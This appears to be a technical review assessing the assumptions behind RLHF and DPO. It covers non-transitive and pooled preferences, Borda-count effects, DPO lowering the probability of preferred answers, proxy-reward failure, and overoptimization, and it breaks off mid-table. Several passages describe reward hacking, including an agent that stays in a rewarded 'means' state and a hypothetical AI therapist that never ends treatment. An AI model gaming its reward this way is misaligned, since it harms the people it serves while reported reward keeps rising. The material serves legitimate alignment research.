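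*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual outputs. Two groups of five professional designers compared images that four AI models had made for the same prompt, on criteria such as typography and color harmony. Each criterion had 80 prompts. The majority preferences contained a cycle on 6.2% to 15.0% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with the 21.1% expected if raters ranked at random.

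No individual designer's judgments contained a cycle, so all the cycles came from adding up the votes. This is Condorcet's paradox. For example, if one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common order with individual noise, and that the low cycle rates rule out factions. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second doesn't follow. If three designers share one order and the other two share the opposite order, the majority always follows the three, so there are no cycles. Having fewer cycles than random raters is also weak evidence for Bradley-Terry. Five raters with a weak shared order would produce some cycles by chance, and a proper test would compare the observed rate with the rate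 expected from such raters, as Xing did for Chatbot Arena.

A single score can fit competitive games much worse. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, studied matches in StarCraft II, a computer game in which players can choose units that counter an opponent's strategy. In their best predictive model, more than 70% of triples of players violated stochastic transitivity. This is little evidence about chatbots, but it shows how badly a single score can work when success depends on several skills.

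### What a fitted model recovers

Training gives no error message when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training in this case finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, meaning the one with the smallest average KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities. Pairs that appear more often in the data count for more in this average.

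In a simulation with 16 items, one set of models was trained on preferences that fit Bradley-Terry and another on preferences altered so that no Bradley-Terry model could fit them. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the original preferences, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the altered ones. More comparisons reduce the error from noise but not the error from misspecification, which is a mismatch between the assumed model and the process that produced the data.

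Pukdee and colleagues also note that the model is correct by design when developers draw the preferred and rejected answers independently from separate "good" and "bad" sources. They advise being suspicious of the model when the preferred answer is an edited version of the rejected one.

A closest fit sounds harmless, but it can put the answers in the wrong order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if every pair is equally likely to be compared and there are unlimited data, a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that predates machine learning by centuries. In their version, the Borda count of answer $a$ is its average win rate:

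$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is their number, and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen labeler prefers $a$ to $b$. If a model can set each score freely, training changes each answer's score until its predicted number of wins matches the actual number. A higher score always predicts more wins, so the answer with the most wins gets the highest score.

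If preferences do fit the Bradley-Terry model, the Borda count agrees with the true scores. The trouble starts when they don't.

### Uneven attention

Labelers notice some flaws more easily than others. Xing models this by writing the log-odds of a choice as

$$\ell = d + a\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality that the labeler would see after careful thought, $a$ is the attention that this comparison gets, and $d$ is a default tendency, such as a liking for familiar formats. If $a$ is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, Bradley-Terry still holds and attention merely rescales the scores. If it varies between pairs, the log-odds around a loop generally stop adding up to zero.

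One of Xing's numerical examples fits the deposit question well. Take three new answers, P, Q and R, which careful labelers would score at 2, 1 and 0. R gives the wrong deadline for returning a deposit. Q gives the right one, so R's mistake is obvious when the two are side by side. P is the best answer but doesn't mention the deadline, so labelers who compare P with R often miss the mistake. The results might be:

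| Comparison | Difference after careful thought | Share who choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| P against Q | 1 | 60% |
| P against R | 2 | 60% |
| Q against R | 1 | 88% |

The majority picks the better answer in every pair. But P wins 60% of its comparisons on average, while Q wins 64%, with 40% against P and 88% against R. A fitted Bradley-Terry model therefore ranks Q above P, and reinforcement learning would push the policy toward Q, the second-best answer.

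Developers can't tell from the labels alone that this has happened. Xing proves that many combinations of quality, attention and default tendencies produce exactly the same choice probabilities. A split near 50–50 may mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that few people notice. Even if developers knew how much attention each comparison got, with a tenth of the attention they would need roughly 100 times as many labels to find out which answer is better.

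### Labelers who want different things

The Bradley-Terry model can fail on pooled data even if it describes every labeler perfectly. Suppose half the labelers score Answers A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent and choose at random. In the pooled data, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time, and A beats C 74% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model that fits the first two figures predicts 83% for the third. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of groups that each follow one of their own.

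Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. If 80% of users find the information a slight nuisance and lose 1 point each, while the other 20% gain 10 points each, the average effect is a gain of 1.2 points. But 80% of users prefer answers without the information, so the reward model gives it a low score. The split would be the same if the low-income students gained 1,000 points each.

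The Borda count isn't always worse than averaging everyone's scores. It dampens extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to a small group with very strong preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that the two methods rank answers the same way if hidden differences between labelers affect every answer as independent noise of the same kind. Still, a developer who uses Bradley-Terry is adopting a voting rule, usually without meaning to.

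This is a strange rule for the purpose because its result depends on which answers the developer happened to compare. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups. One group scores three answers 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 9 and 4. DPO favors the second answer if the third makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but the first answer if that share rises to 4%, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. They found a similar effect in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. Moderate shifts in how often each response appeared as an alternative changed which one ranked first.

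Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of pooling on real preference data. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which labelers judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, and the combined data did not indicate which criterion applied to each pair. Then they tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from a chatbot. Each test pair had one safe and one harmful answer.

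| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with labelers on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, a range of scores per answer, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows the proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores. Judging an answer by the low end of its distribution penalizes answers on which the criteria conflict. This roughly halved the rate of harmful choices but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points.

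The experiment tested only reward models, not chatbots trained with them. It also used data for which Anthropic had recorded the criterion applied to each pair, so a developer could train two reward models, one for each criterion. A developer couldn't do that if labelers read the same instructions differently and nobody recorded it.

### Why pairwise labels don't reveal the groups

A developer might hope to find the groups in the labels and treat them separately. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that this is impossible if the labels are anonymous and every labeler must choose. An even split on one pair of answers could have at least three explanations:

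| What is going on | Anonymous labels | Same person asked twice gives different answers | Would choose "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers at random | 50–50 | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps have firm, opposite views | 50–50 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires one | 50–50 | 50% | 100% |

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If individual annotators waver, their disagreement is noise, and more labels will average it out. If they fall into firm camps, the developer has a reason to personalize answers, or at least to decide openly whose preference should win. If nobody has a preference, the developer should ask a better question. When the labels are anonymous forced choices, the developer can only guess which remedy is right.

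Two changes to data collection would solve this problem. Asking some labelers the same question twice identifies the camps, because subtracting the rate at which one person disagrees with herself from the rate at which two people disagree gives exactly half of the persistent disagreement. Adding a "no preference" button identifies the missing preferences. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on synthetic data, and their model assumes that a person's two answers are independent given her views. Real labelers may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make uncertain labelers appear to hold firm views.

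The agreement rate of about 73% among InstructGPT's labelers also doesn't show why they disagreed. The remaining 27% could be due to carelessness or to settled and opposite views.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarizes an analysis of DPO by Chidambaram and colleagues, who found that comparisons of two responses can mix different groups' preferences so that they can't be separated afterward, and that developers may need richer feedback, such as preferences among three responses. Raheja and Pochhi report that identifying types of labelers requires rankings of three or more responses. OpenAI had such rankings for InstructGPT and split them into pairs for training.

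Knowing who gave each label helps even without repeated questions. Shirali and colleagues designed an approximate correction to DPO that needs only two labels from each person. They also found a loss function that leads to the best policy for the average user, but it requires every type of user to label every pair, and it learns only from pairs on which all the types agree. They proved that no loss of this kind can learn from the other pairs.

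### Is the order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the correct order. This is the best defense of Bradley-Terry, because it means the model's probabilities don't have to be right. A developer who generates ten answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will keep the same answer if the scores change but their order doesn't. On this view, it hardly matters whether labelers' errors follow a logistic or a normal distribution.

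Sun and colleagues go further and drop the Bradley-Terry formula. They train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, and use its output as the reward. Across more than 12,000 training runs with six language models and two datasets, this proved a workable alternative.

The defense succeeds against one criticism, that the S-shaped curve is arbitrary. For reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, though, putting the answers in the right order isn't enough, because the optimal policy also depends on the size of the score differences. With $\beta=1$, changing the scores of two answers from 2 and 1 to 10 and 1 keeps their order but makes the odds of the first over the second about 3,000 times higher. If every score doubles, the developer can compensate by doubling $\beta$, but no single change to $\beta$ can compensate for stretching some differences more than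 others.

A bigger problem is that Sun and colleagues assume every answer has one true value. Their theorems show that a reward model can recover the true order from noisy labels if such an order exists and labelers are more likely to get each pair right than wrong. They also assume that labelers' accuracy rises steadily with the difference in quality. That assumption fails in the example of P, Q and R, so the fitted Bradley-Terry model gets the order wrong even though the other two conditions hold. In the Pell Grant example, there is no shared order to recover. The defense also replaces the original claim, that the model predicts labelers' choices, with the claim that it ranks answers correctly, which needs separate evidence.

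### Models without a score

The alternative to assigning scores is a general preference model, which takes two answers and predicts which one people will prefer, so it can represent cycles. There may then be no best answer to aim for, so Nash learning from human feedback has a different goal, which Raheja and Pochhi define as a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy. In rock-paper-scissors, that policy plays each move a third of the time. Among P, Q and R, it always gives P, which is correct.

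A general preference model fixes cycles and some of the errors from uneven attention, but not the problem of groups. The Pell Grant information still loses by 80 to 20, because the model also counts votes and ignores how much people care. It also doesn't help if most labelers miss a flaw and choose the worse answer. Xing notes that even if the model learns the observed choices accurately, those choices may not reflect what people would think after careful consideration.

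Mixture models represent the groups directly by giving each one its own Bradley-Terry scores. Fang and colleagues call these models notoriously difficult to analyze, and the identification problem returns when the pairwise labels are anonymous. Mixture models are also unnecessary where people mostly agree. Zhu and colleagues recommend a single set of scores for the designers in their study, with more weight on the pairs where the designers agreed.

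### Grade

The assumption is false for general-purpose chatbots, whose developers pool labels from people who want different things. On Anthropic's data, a reward model trained to give a single score for two criteria preferred the harmful answer on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness alone. This error can't be excused on the grounds that only the order of the answers matters, because the model put the answers in the wrong order.

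The claim that preferences contain no cycles would get a better grade on its own. Xing measured only a tiny loss on Chatbot Arena, so the claim looks tolerable for ranking whole chatbots, but it remains untested for individual answers. The full assumption might also be tolerable for a developer with a narrow task and one clear criterion. The cheapest way to start would be to ask a few hundred labelers the same questions twice.

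## The assumption that reward is monotone

Even if a single score described what people want, a developer would still need two separate assumptions, both of which researchers call "monotone." The first is that training a model on a labeler's judgment that "A is better than B" makes it more likely to write A. The second is that when the reward goes up, the quality of the result, such as a chatbot's advice to tenants, does not go down.

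DPO can make A less likely even though A is the better answer. If the reward model overrates answers like B, RLHF can leave tenants worse off even when it makes exactly the highest-scoring answers more likely.

### Preferred answers that become less likely

In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) tested the training claim by running DPO on six of Meta's Llama models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, using preference pairs from the public dataset UltraFeedback. At each training step, they measured how the scores of the preferred and rejected answers changed. If the claim held, the preferred answer's score would always rise and the rejected answer's would always fall, but each score sometimes moved the opposite way. Models fresh from pretraining did somewhat better than models already tuned to follow instructions, though the team calls this pattern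 far from robust.

The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose training lowers the natural logarithm of A's probability from −40 to −43 and B's from −42 to −50. The gap grows from 2 to 7, and with $\beta=0.1$ the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.47, so training appears to be working. But A is now about 20 times less likely, and B about 3,000 times less likely.

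Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever A and B lose goes to answers outside the pair, which the labeler never compared. This may be harmless. The exact wording of A started with a probability of only about 4 in a billion billion, and if what it loses goes to a paraphrase, tenants get the same advice. It is a problem if the probability goes to bad answers. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a result by Razin and colleagues that DPO can move probability toward undesirable outputs when answers are a single token long. For example, training a model to say "rarely" instead of "never" could lead it to say "always".

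Similarity between the two answers seems to be an important cause. If A and B share most of their wording, lowering B's probability also lowers the probability of the shared wording. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred answers lost probability on test data too, and named the similarity between paired answers as a major factor. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a training step on a single pair hardly affected unrelated answers, and suggests that spillover between answers with related meanings may explain the drop.

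*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that the drop in the probability of preferred answers is part of learning, not a defect. Preferred answers in training data are often ones the model already found very likely. If good behavior in a complex task means spreading probability over many acceptable answers, the probability of these already likely answers has to fall. This is plausible for general instruction-following, but the paper offers it as a hypothesis. The probability would also fall if the model were shifting toward bad advice instead of good paraphrases, so developers have to sample the trained model's answers and read them to tell which is happening.

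### What a preference label guarantees

Bareilles and colleagues classify the possible guarantees in two ways. Pairwise monotonicity means that adding the label "A is better than B" does not shrink the gap between A's score and B's, while individual monotonicity means that it does not lower A's score or raise B's. Either guarantee can be local or global. A local guarantee holds when the new label has a tiny weight and the model stays near its old optimum. A global guarantee holds for any dataset and any number of added labels.

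| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Proved for DPO, under conditions | Proved for losses with a single optimum, for example when scores are a linear function of the parameters |
| Individual | Proved only if no answer's score responds more to another answer than to itself | Proved for models that store a separate score for every answer |

Their main theorem covers the top left cell. If a label with a small weight $\varepsilon$ joins the dataset, the gap between the two scores changes by approximately

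$$\Delta s \;\approx\; \varepsilon\,k\;g^{\top}H^{-1}g$$

Here $k$ is how steeply the loss falls as the gap grows, $g$ is the gradient of the gap (how the gap responds to each parameter), and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the old optimum. For DPO, $k$ is always positive. If $H$ is positive definite, meaning the loss curves upward in every direction, the rest of the product is positive too, and the gap grows.

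The same calculation shows why A's own score can fall. Suppose training on A moves A's score with strength 1, training on B moves B's score with strength 4, and training on either one moves the other's score with strength 1.5. Raising A and lowering B then changes A's score by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and B's by 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. The gap grows by 2 although both scores fall. To rule this out, every possible answer's score would have to respond at least as strongly to training on that answer as to training on any other. Bareilles and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that any language model meets this condition, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Models that store a separate score for every answer meet it, but they learn nothing about answers that labelers haven't compared, so they are useless as chatbots.

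The theorem requires that the scores change smoothly with the parameters, that the gap respond to at least one parameter, and that the model be at an optimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. But developers usually stop training a large network before it reaches any optimum. According to a companion result that doesn't require an optimum, a small enough training step on a single pair widens that pair's gap. Real training steps combine many pairs, however, and the other pairs can counteract the widening.

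Some alternatives to DPO fall outside the theorem. SLiC's loss has a kink, so the calculus behind the proof doesn't apply. IPO's loss pulls the gap toward a target of 1, so if the gap is already 3, another label in favor of A can shrink it. Bareilles and colleagues classify SimPO's loss as depending on more than the difference in scores, which puts it outside the framework altogether. None of this shows that these methods work worse than DPO.

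The gap can also grow without putting the answers in the right order. If B starts 6 ahead of A and training reduces its lead to 2, pairwise monotonicity holds, but the model still prefers B. Bareilles and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues showing that preference learning often fails to recover the order in the labels.

### Attributes that the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the standard model of how the outcome claim fails. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, and value rises with each. The proxy reward rises with every attribute it includes, but it omits at least one. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, increasing one attribute reduces another.

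Their example is a website that recommends content. Its value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. With starting values chosen here for illustration, and zero as the lowest possible level of each attribute, the optimization could go like this:

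| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, while total value improves and then falls below where it started. A developer who checked only the first half would conclude that the reward works.

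Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If any were higher, the optimizer could trade a little of it for more of something the reward counts. Whether this is disastrous depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. In their second theorem, they show that optimizing any incomplete reward eventually drives value below any given level, provided some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This result holds if and only if, for every level of value, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, this means that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad.

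In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the omitted attributes may have a high minimum. In one example, value is the sum of happiness and beauty, the reward counts only happiness, and neither can fall below zero. Pure reward-seeking ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is worse than starting with 3 units of each but better than starting with 2 of each. The condition is too strong because it excludes every measure of value that has a worst possible level, and proxies can clearly fail under those measures too.

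Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute omitted from the reward is above its minimum today and every feasible world where it falls to that minimum is worse than today's. Unlimited optimization then leads to a worse world than today's. This version is more useful to an auditor because it concerns the actual product. If a chatbot's tenancy advice is mostly accurate now, and no improvement in tone could make up for losing all accuracy, a reward that ignores accuracy will eventually do harm. Like the original theorems, the condition doesn't indicate how soon.

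### Rewarding the means

A reward can also fail by including too much. People often judge a situation by where it is leading, so a reward model fitted to their choices may reward steps toward a goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses an example with only three states to show how badly this can go.

An agent starts in a common state, where the reward is 0. At each step that it tries to leave, it has a small probability of reaching the means state, where the reward is −1 because being there takes effort. From there it can stay or move to the end state, which gives a large reward $M$ and then returns the agent to the common state. Suppose $M=100$, each attempt to leave the common state has a 1% chance of success, and the proxy reward is correct except that it gives $M/20=5$ in the means state.

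| What the agent does | Average true reward per step | Average proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going for the end | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays at the means | −1 | 5 |

The agent that maximizes the proxy stays at the means forever, which is the worst possible result. With these numbers, any proxy reward above 0.99 for the means causes this, so an error of less than 2% of the value of the end is enough.

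Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for this example, but they name two properties that make other environments vulnerable: high-reward states are hard to revisit, and the agent can stay indefinitely in promising but unrewarding states. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has both. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose reward model gives reward for each short period in which a patient resists a compulsion. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the therapist's best policy is never to finish the treatment.

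Learned rewards tend to contain this error because of how developers fit them. Christiano and colleagues' method attributes each choice between two clips to the rewards within them. If people also consider what will happen after a clip ends, the method counts the reward they anticipate as reward within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons of single steps that link all the states, the fitted reward equals each state's long-run value plus a constant. Standard RLHF for chatbots treats one answer as the whole episode, so this failure is less of a concern there than for agents that work on a task for hours.

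### How accurate a reward would have to be

More careful specification may not solve the problem. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove that several strong tests of a proxy would fail to rule out a catastrophic one, meaning one that drives expected value to its lowest possible level as optimization becomes unlimited, whatever the optimizer.

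Their results cover three kinds of world. In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that tolerates an error on a single state. In their railroad example, an agent sets two switches, and people value the four combinations at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A proxy that matches the first three values but gives the crash a 1 is right about 75% of the combinations, yet an agent that maximizes it causes the crash. In a continuous, bounded world, no limit on the size or frequency of errors is strict enough to rule out catastrophe, because the proxy can match human values everywhere except for a thin spike at the worst state. When value depends on a list of attributes and the feasible set is bounded, even a proxy that includes every attribute can fail by trading them off at the wrong rates. For example, an agent that runs a restaurant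 and cares about both meals served and customer satisfaction might sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

These theorems show that bad proxies exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call the proxy with the spike unnatural. Still, the theorems show that a reward model's agreement with people on 95% of a test set proves little, since optimization may find answers like the other 5%.

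Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a safe reward must contain. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set no higher than what an agent would achieve by acting without any knowledge. To stay above the threshold, the proxy $\hat r$ must satisfy

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,D(v\,\|\,w)$$

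The left side is the information the proxy carries about the true reward $r^*$. On the right, $p$ is the best average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one chosen outcome, $v$ is the safety threshold, and $w$ is slightly more than the value from maximizing an arbitrary reward. $D$ is the KL divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities $v$ and $w$.

With $v=0.5$ and $w=0.001$, $D$ is about 4 bits. If no particular outcome is achievable more than one time in a million, the reward must contain 4 million bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so supplying them all takes at least 4 million comparisons, more than InstructGPT's labelers produced. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger.

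The bound assumes that the agent knows its environment and optimizes a fixed reward perfectly. It also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one power cut is bad learns nothing about other power cuts. A second theorem relaxes this by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value, but the groups are still independent. Human values have much more structure, and a reward model built on a pretrained language model already contains much of it. The theorem is a strong argument against perfectly optimizing a fixed reward, but its figures can't be used to estimate how many labels a chatbot needs.

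### What the experiments found

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, produced the best-known measurements. Asking people to judge every policy would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. Smaller reward models learned from its labels, and the team then optimized against the small models and checked the results with the gold one. The small models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then often fell, a pattern called overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, they described the gold score with the formula

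$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and data. With made-up values of $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, quality peaks at a KL of 20 and is back to its starting level at 148. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger reward models and more training data reduce the problem.

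Overoptimization occurs even in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length, which such training tends to inflate, did not remove the decline. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that overoptimization also persists when developers skip training and pick the highest-scoring of several answers.

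More recent experiments have tested what keeps the curve rising. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeated the cycle of labeling, reward modeling and policy training. Overoptimization shrank from round to round as the reward models improved, but it never disappeared, and the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, although it limited how far the policy could improve.

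Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and collected up to 300,000 comparisons. The improvement in gold score followed

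$$\text{gain}\;\propto\;\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the distance that the policy may move. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and it held with noisy labels and for two ways of optimizing.

The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Under the simple form of the law, the limit for 300,000 comparisons is a KL of about 13. The law also implies that even a modest improvement requires much more data. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only 25%, and doubling to 600,000 adds less than 3%.

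All of these experiments used an AI model to judge quality, so they can't show where quality peaks for human users. A gold model may also make some of the same errors as the reward models trained on its labels. If so, the real decline in quality would start earlier than the measured one.

### Stopping in time

The usual reply is that nobody optimizes without limit, and a proxy can be useful as long as developers don't optimize it too strongly. An invented example shows why. Suppose that the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward adds an error of the same size. But one answer in 1,000, whatever its quality, triggers a flaw in the reward model and scores 20. If the developer samples 10 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, its average quality is about 1.1. If the developer samples 10,000, the selected answer almost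 certainly triggered the flaw, and average quality drops back to 0. A test set of 100 answers would miss the flaw nine times out of ten.

Rare but huge errors can make the assumption fail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result in which strong optimization becomes useless and then harmful as large errors become more common relative to large differences in quality. Without the flaw in the example above, an answer with a higher reward is better on average at every reward level, although each extra point of reward adds only half a point of quality.

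Theory supports the reply too. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law in the same 2026 paper as the information bound. Under this law, however small the limit on the information a proxy may carry, some proxy within that limit beats acting without information at some level of optimization, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. Their proof limits the agent with a KL penalty of the same form as the one in RLHF. Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers, a design by Jessica Taylor in which the agent picks at random from, say, the top 10% of actions instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

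Developers can also change the reward during optimization. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an agent reaches the best possible state if its designers keep updating the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most and least, while everything else stays fixed. Neth objects that designers who could measure all of this would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a less demanding approach, "chill optimization", in which developers optimize the best available proxy, stop when things start to get worse, and look for a better proxy.

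The reply is right, but it narrows the original claim from "higher reward is better" to "higher reward is better up to a certain point", which in Mäki's terms is an applicability assumption. A developer who relies on it has to show that training stops before that point. The drift penalty alone doesn't show this, because someone chose its strength. The reward doesn't show it either, because it keeps rising after quality has peaked. The developer needs new judgments of quality from outside the reward model at several stages of training, and these are the expensive judgments that the reward model was supposed to replace.

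### Grade

Experiments refute the training claim for DPO. Preferred answers lost score in Bareilles and colleagues' experiments and lost probability on test data in *DPO-Shift*. This matters because the lost probability can go to undesirable answers. The weaker claim, that the gap between preferred and rejected answers grows, is untested for full training runs. The theorem behind it applies near an optimum, and nobody has shown that large language models meet its conditions.

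Experiments also refute the outcome claim. Quality fell while reward rose with several sizes of reward model and with both RLHF and DPO, and OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of a related failure. The narrower claim, that reward tracks quality within a stated KL budget, could be tolerable for a particular chatbot. To justify that grade, the developer would have to save copies of the policy at several distances from the starting point, have people compare their answers, and release a copy from before quality peaks.

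## The assumption that people choose nearly rationally

New human judgments can catch a fall in quality only if people's choices reveal what they want. Developers assume that people pick whatever best serves their aims, apart from random slips. Researchers have examined this assumption most closely in inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behavior, such as the routes drivers choose.

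How much a wrong reward matters depends on what it is used for. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish imitating people from finding out what they want. A robot that copies a cook's movements well does its job even if it has inferred the wrong reward from them. An assistant that acts on a person's behalf needs the right reward, because it will meet situations in which nobody has observed that person's choices.

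Behavior alone can't show what someone wants. A person who keeps losing at chess may be a weak player who wants to win or a strong one who wants to lose. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a person's reward and her way of acting on it generally can't both be inferred from her behavior. An analyst therefore needs a behavioral model, a rule for how behavior follows from reward, and has to either assume one or learn one from data.

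### Three models of behavior

Two of the three common models, optimality and Boltzmann rationality, rely on the value of an action. This value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the total reward a person would collect by taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting perfectly from then on. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1.

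The simplest model is optimality, in which the person always takes an action with the highest $Q^*$. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for slips:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

The sum runs over all the actions available in $s$. The parameter $\beta$ measures how consistent the person is and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the drift penalty. At $\beta=0$ she chooses at random. As $\beta$ increases, she picks the best action more reliably, and she makes large mistakes less often than small ones. With two actions and $\beta=1$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model with $Q^*$ as the score, so developers who fit a reward model to preference pairs treat their labelers as Boltzmann-rational.

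In the maximum causal entropy model, the person maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\big(R_t+\alpha H_t\big)\Big]$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H_t$ is the entropy (unpredictability) of her choice there, and $\alpha$ is a weight. Such a person gives up some reward to keep her options open. Suppose that one door leads to a single prize worth 1, and another leads to ten prizes worth 1 each, of which she may take one. A Boltzmann-rational person has no preference between the doors. With $\alpha=1$ and no discounting, the maximum causal entropy model predicts that she picks the second door 10 times out of 11.

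### What each model tolerates

None of these models describes people exactly, so an analyst needs to know which inaccuracies are harmless. Skalse and Abate consider an analyst with unlimited observations of a person's behavior. The person uses one rule to choose actions based on her true reward, but the analyst assumes a different rule and finds a reward that would produce the same behavior under it. The assumed rule is robust to this mistake if, for every possible true reward, the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one.

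They treat two rewards as equivalent in a weaker sense if both have the same best policies, and in a stronger sense if both rank all policies in the same order. The stronger sense matters if the best policy can't be achieved.

| Assumed model | When the inferred reward has the right best policies | When it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only if the person is exactly optimal and uses every optimal action | No guarantee, even if the person is optimal |
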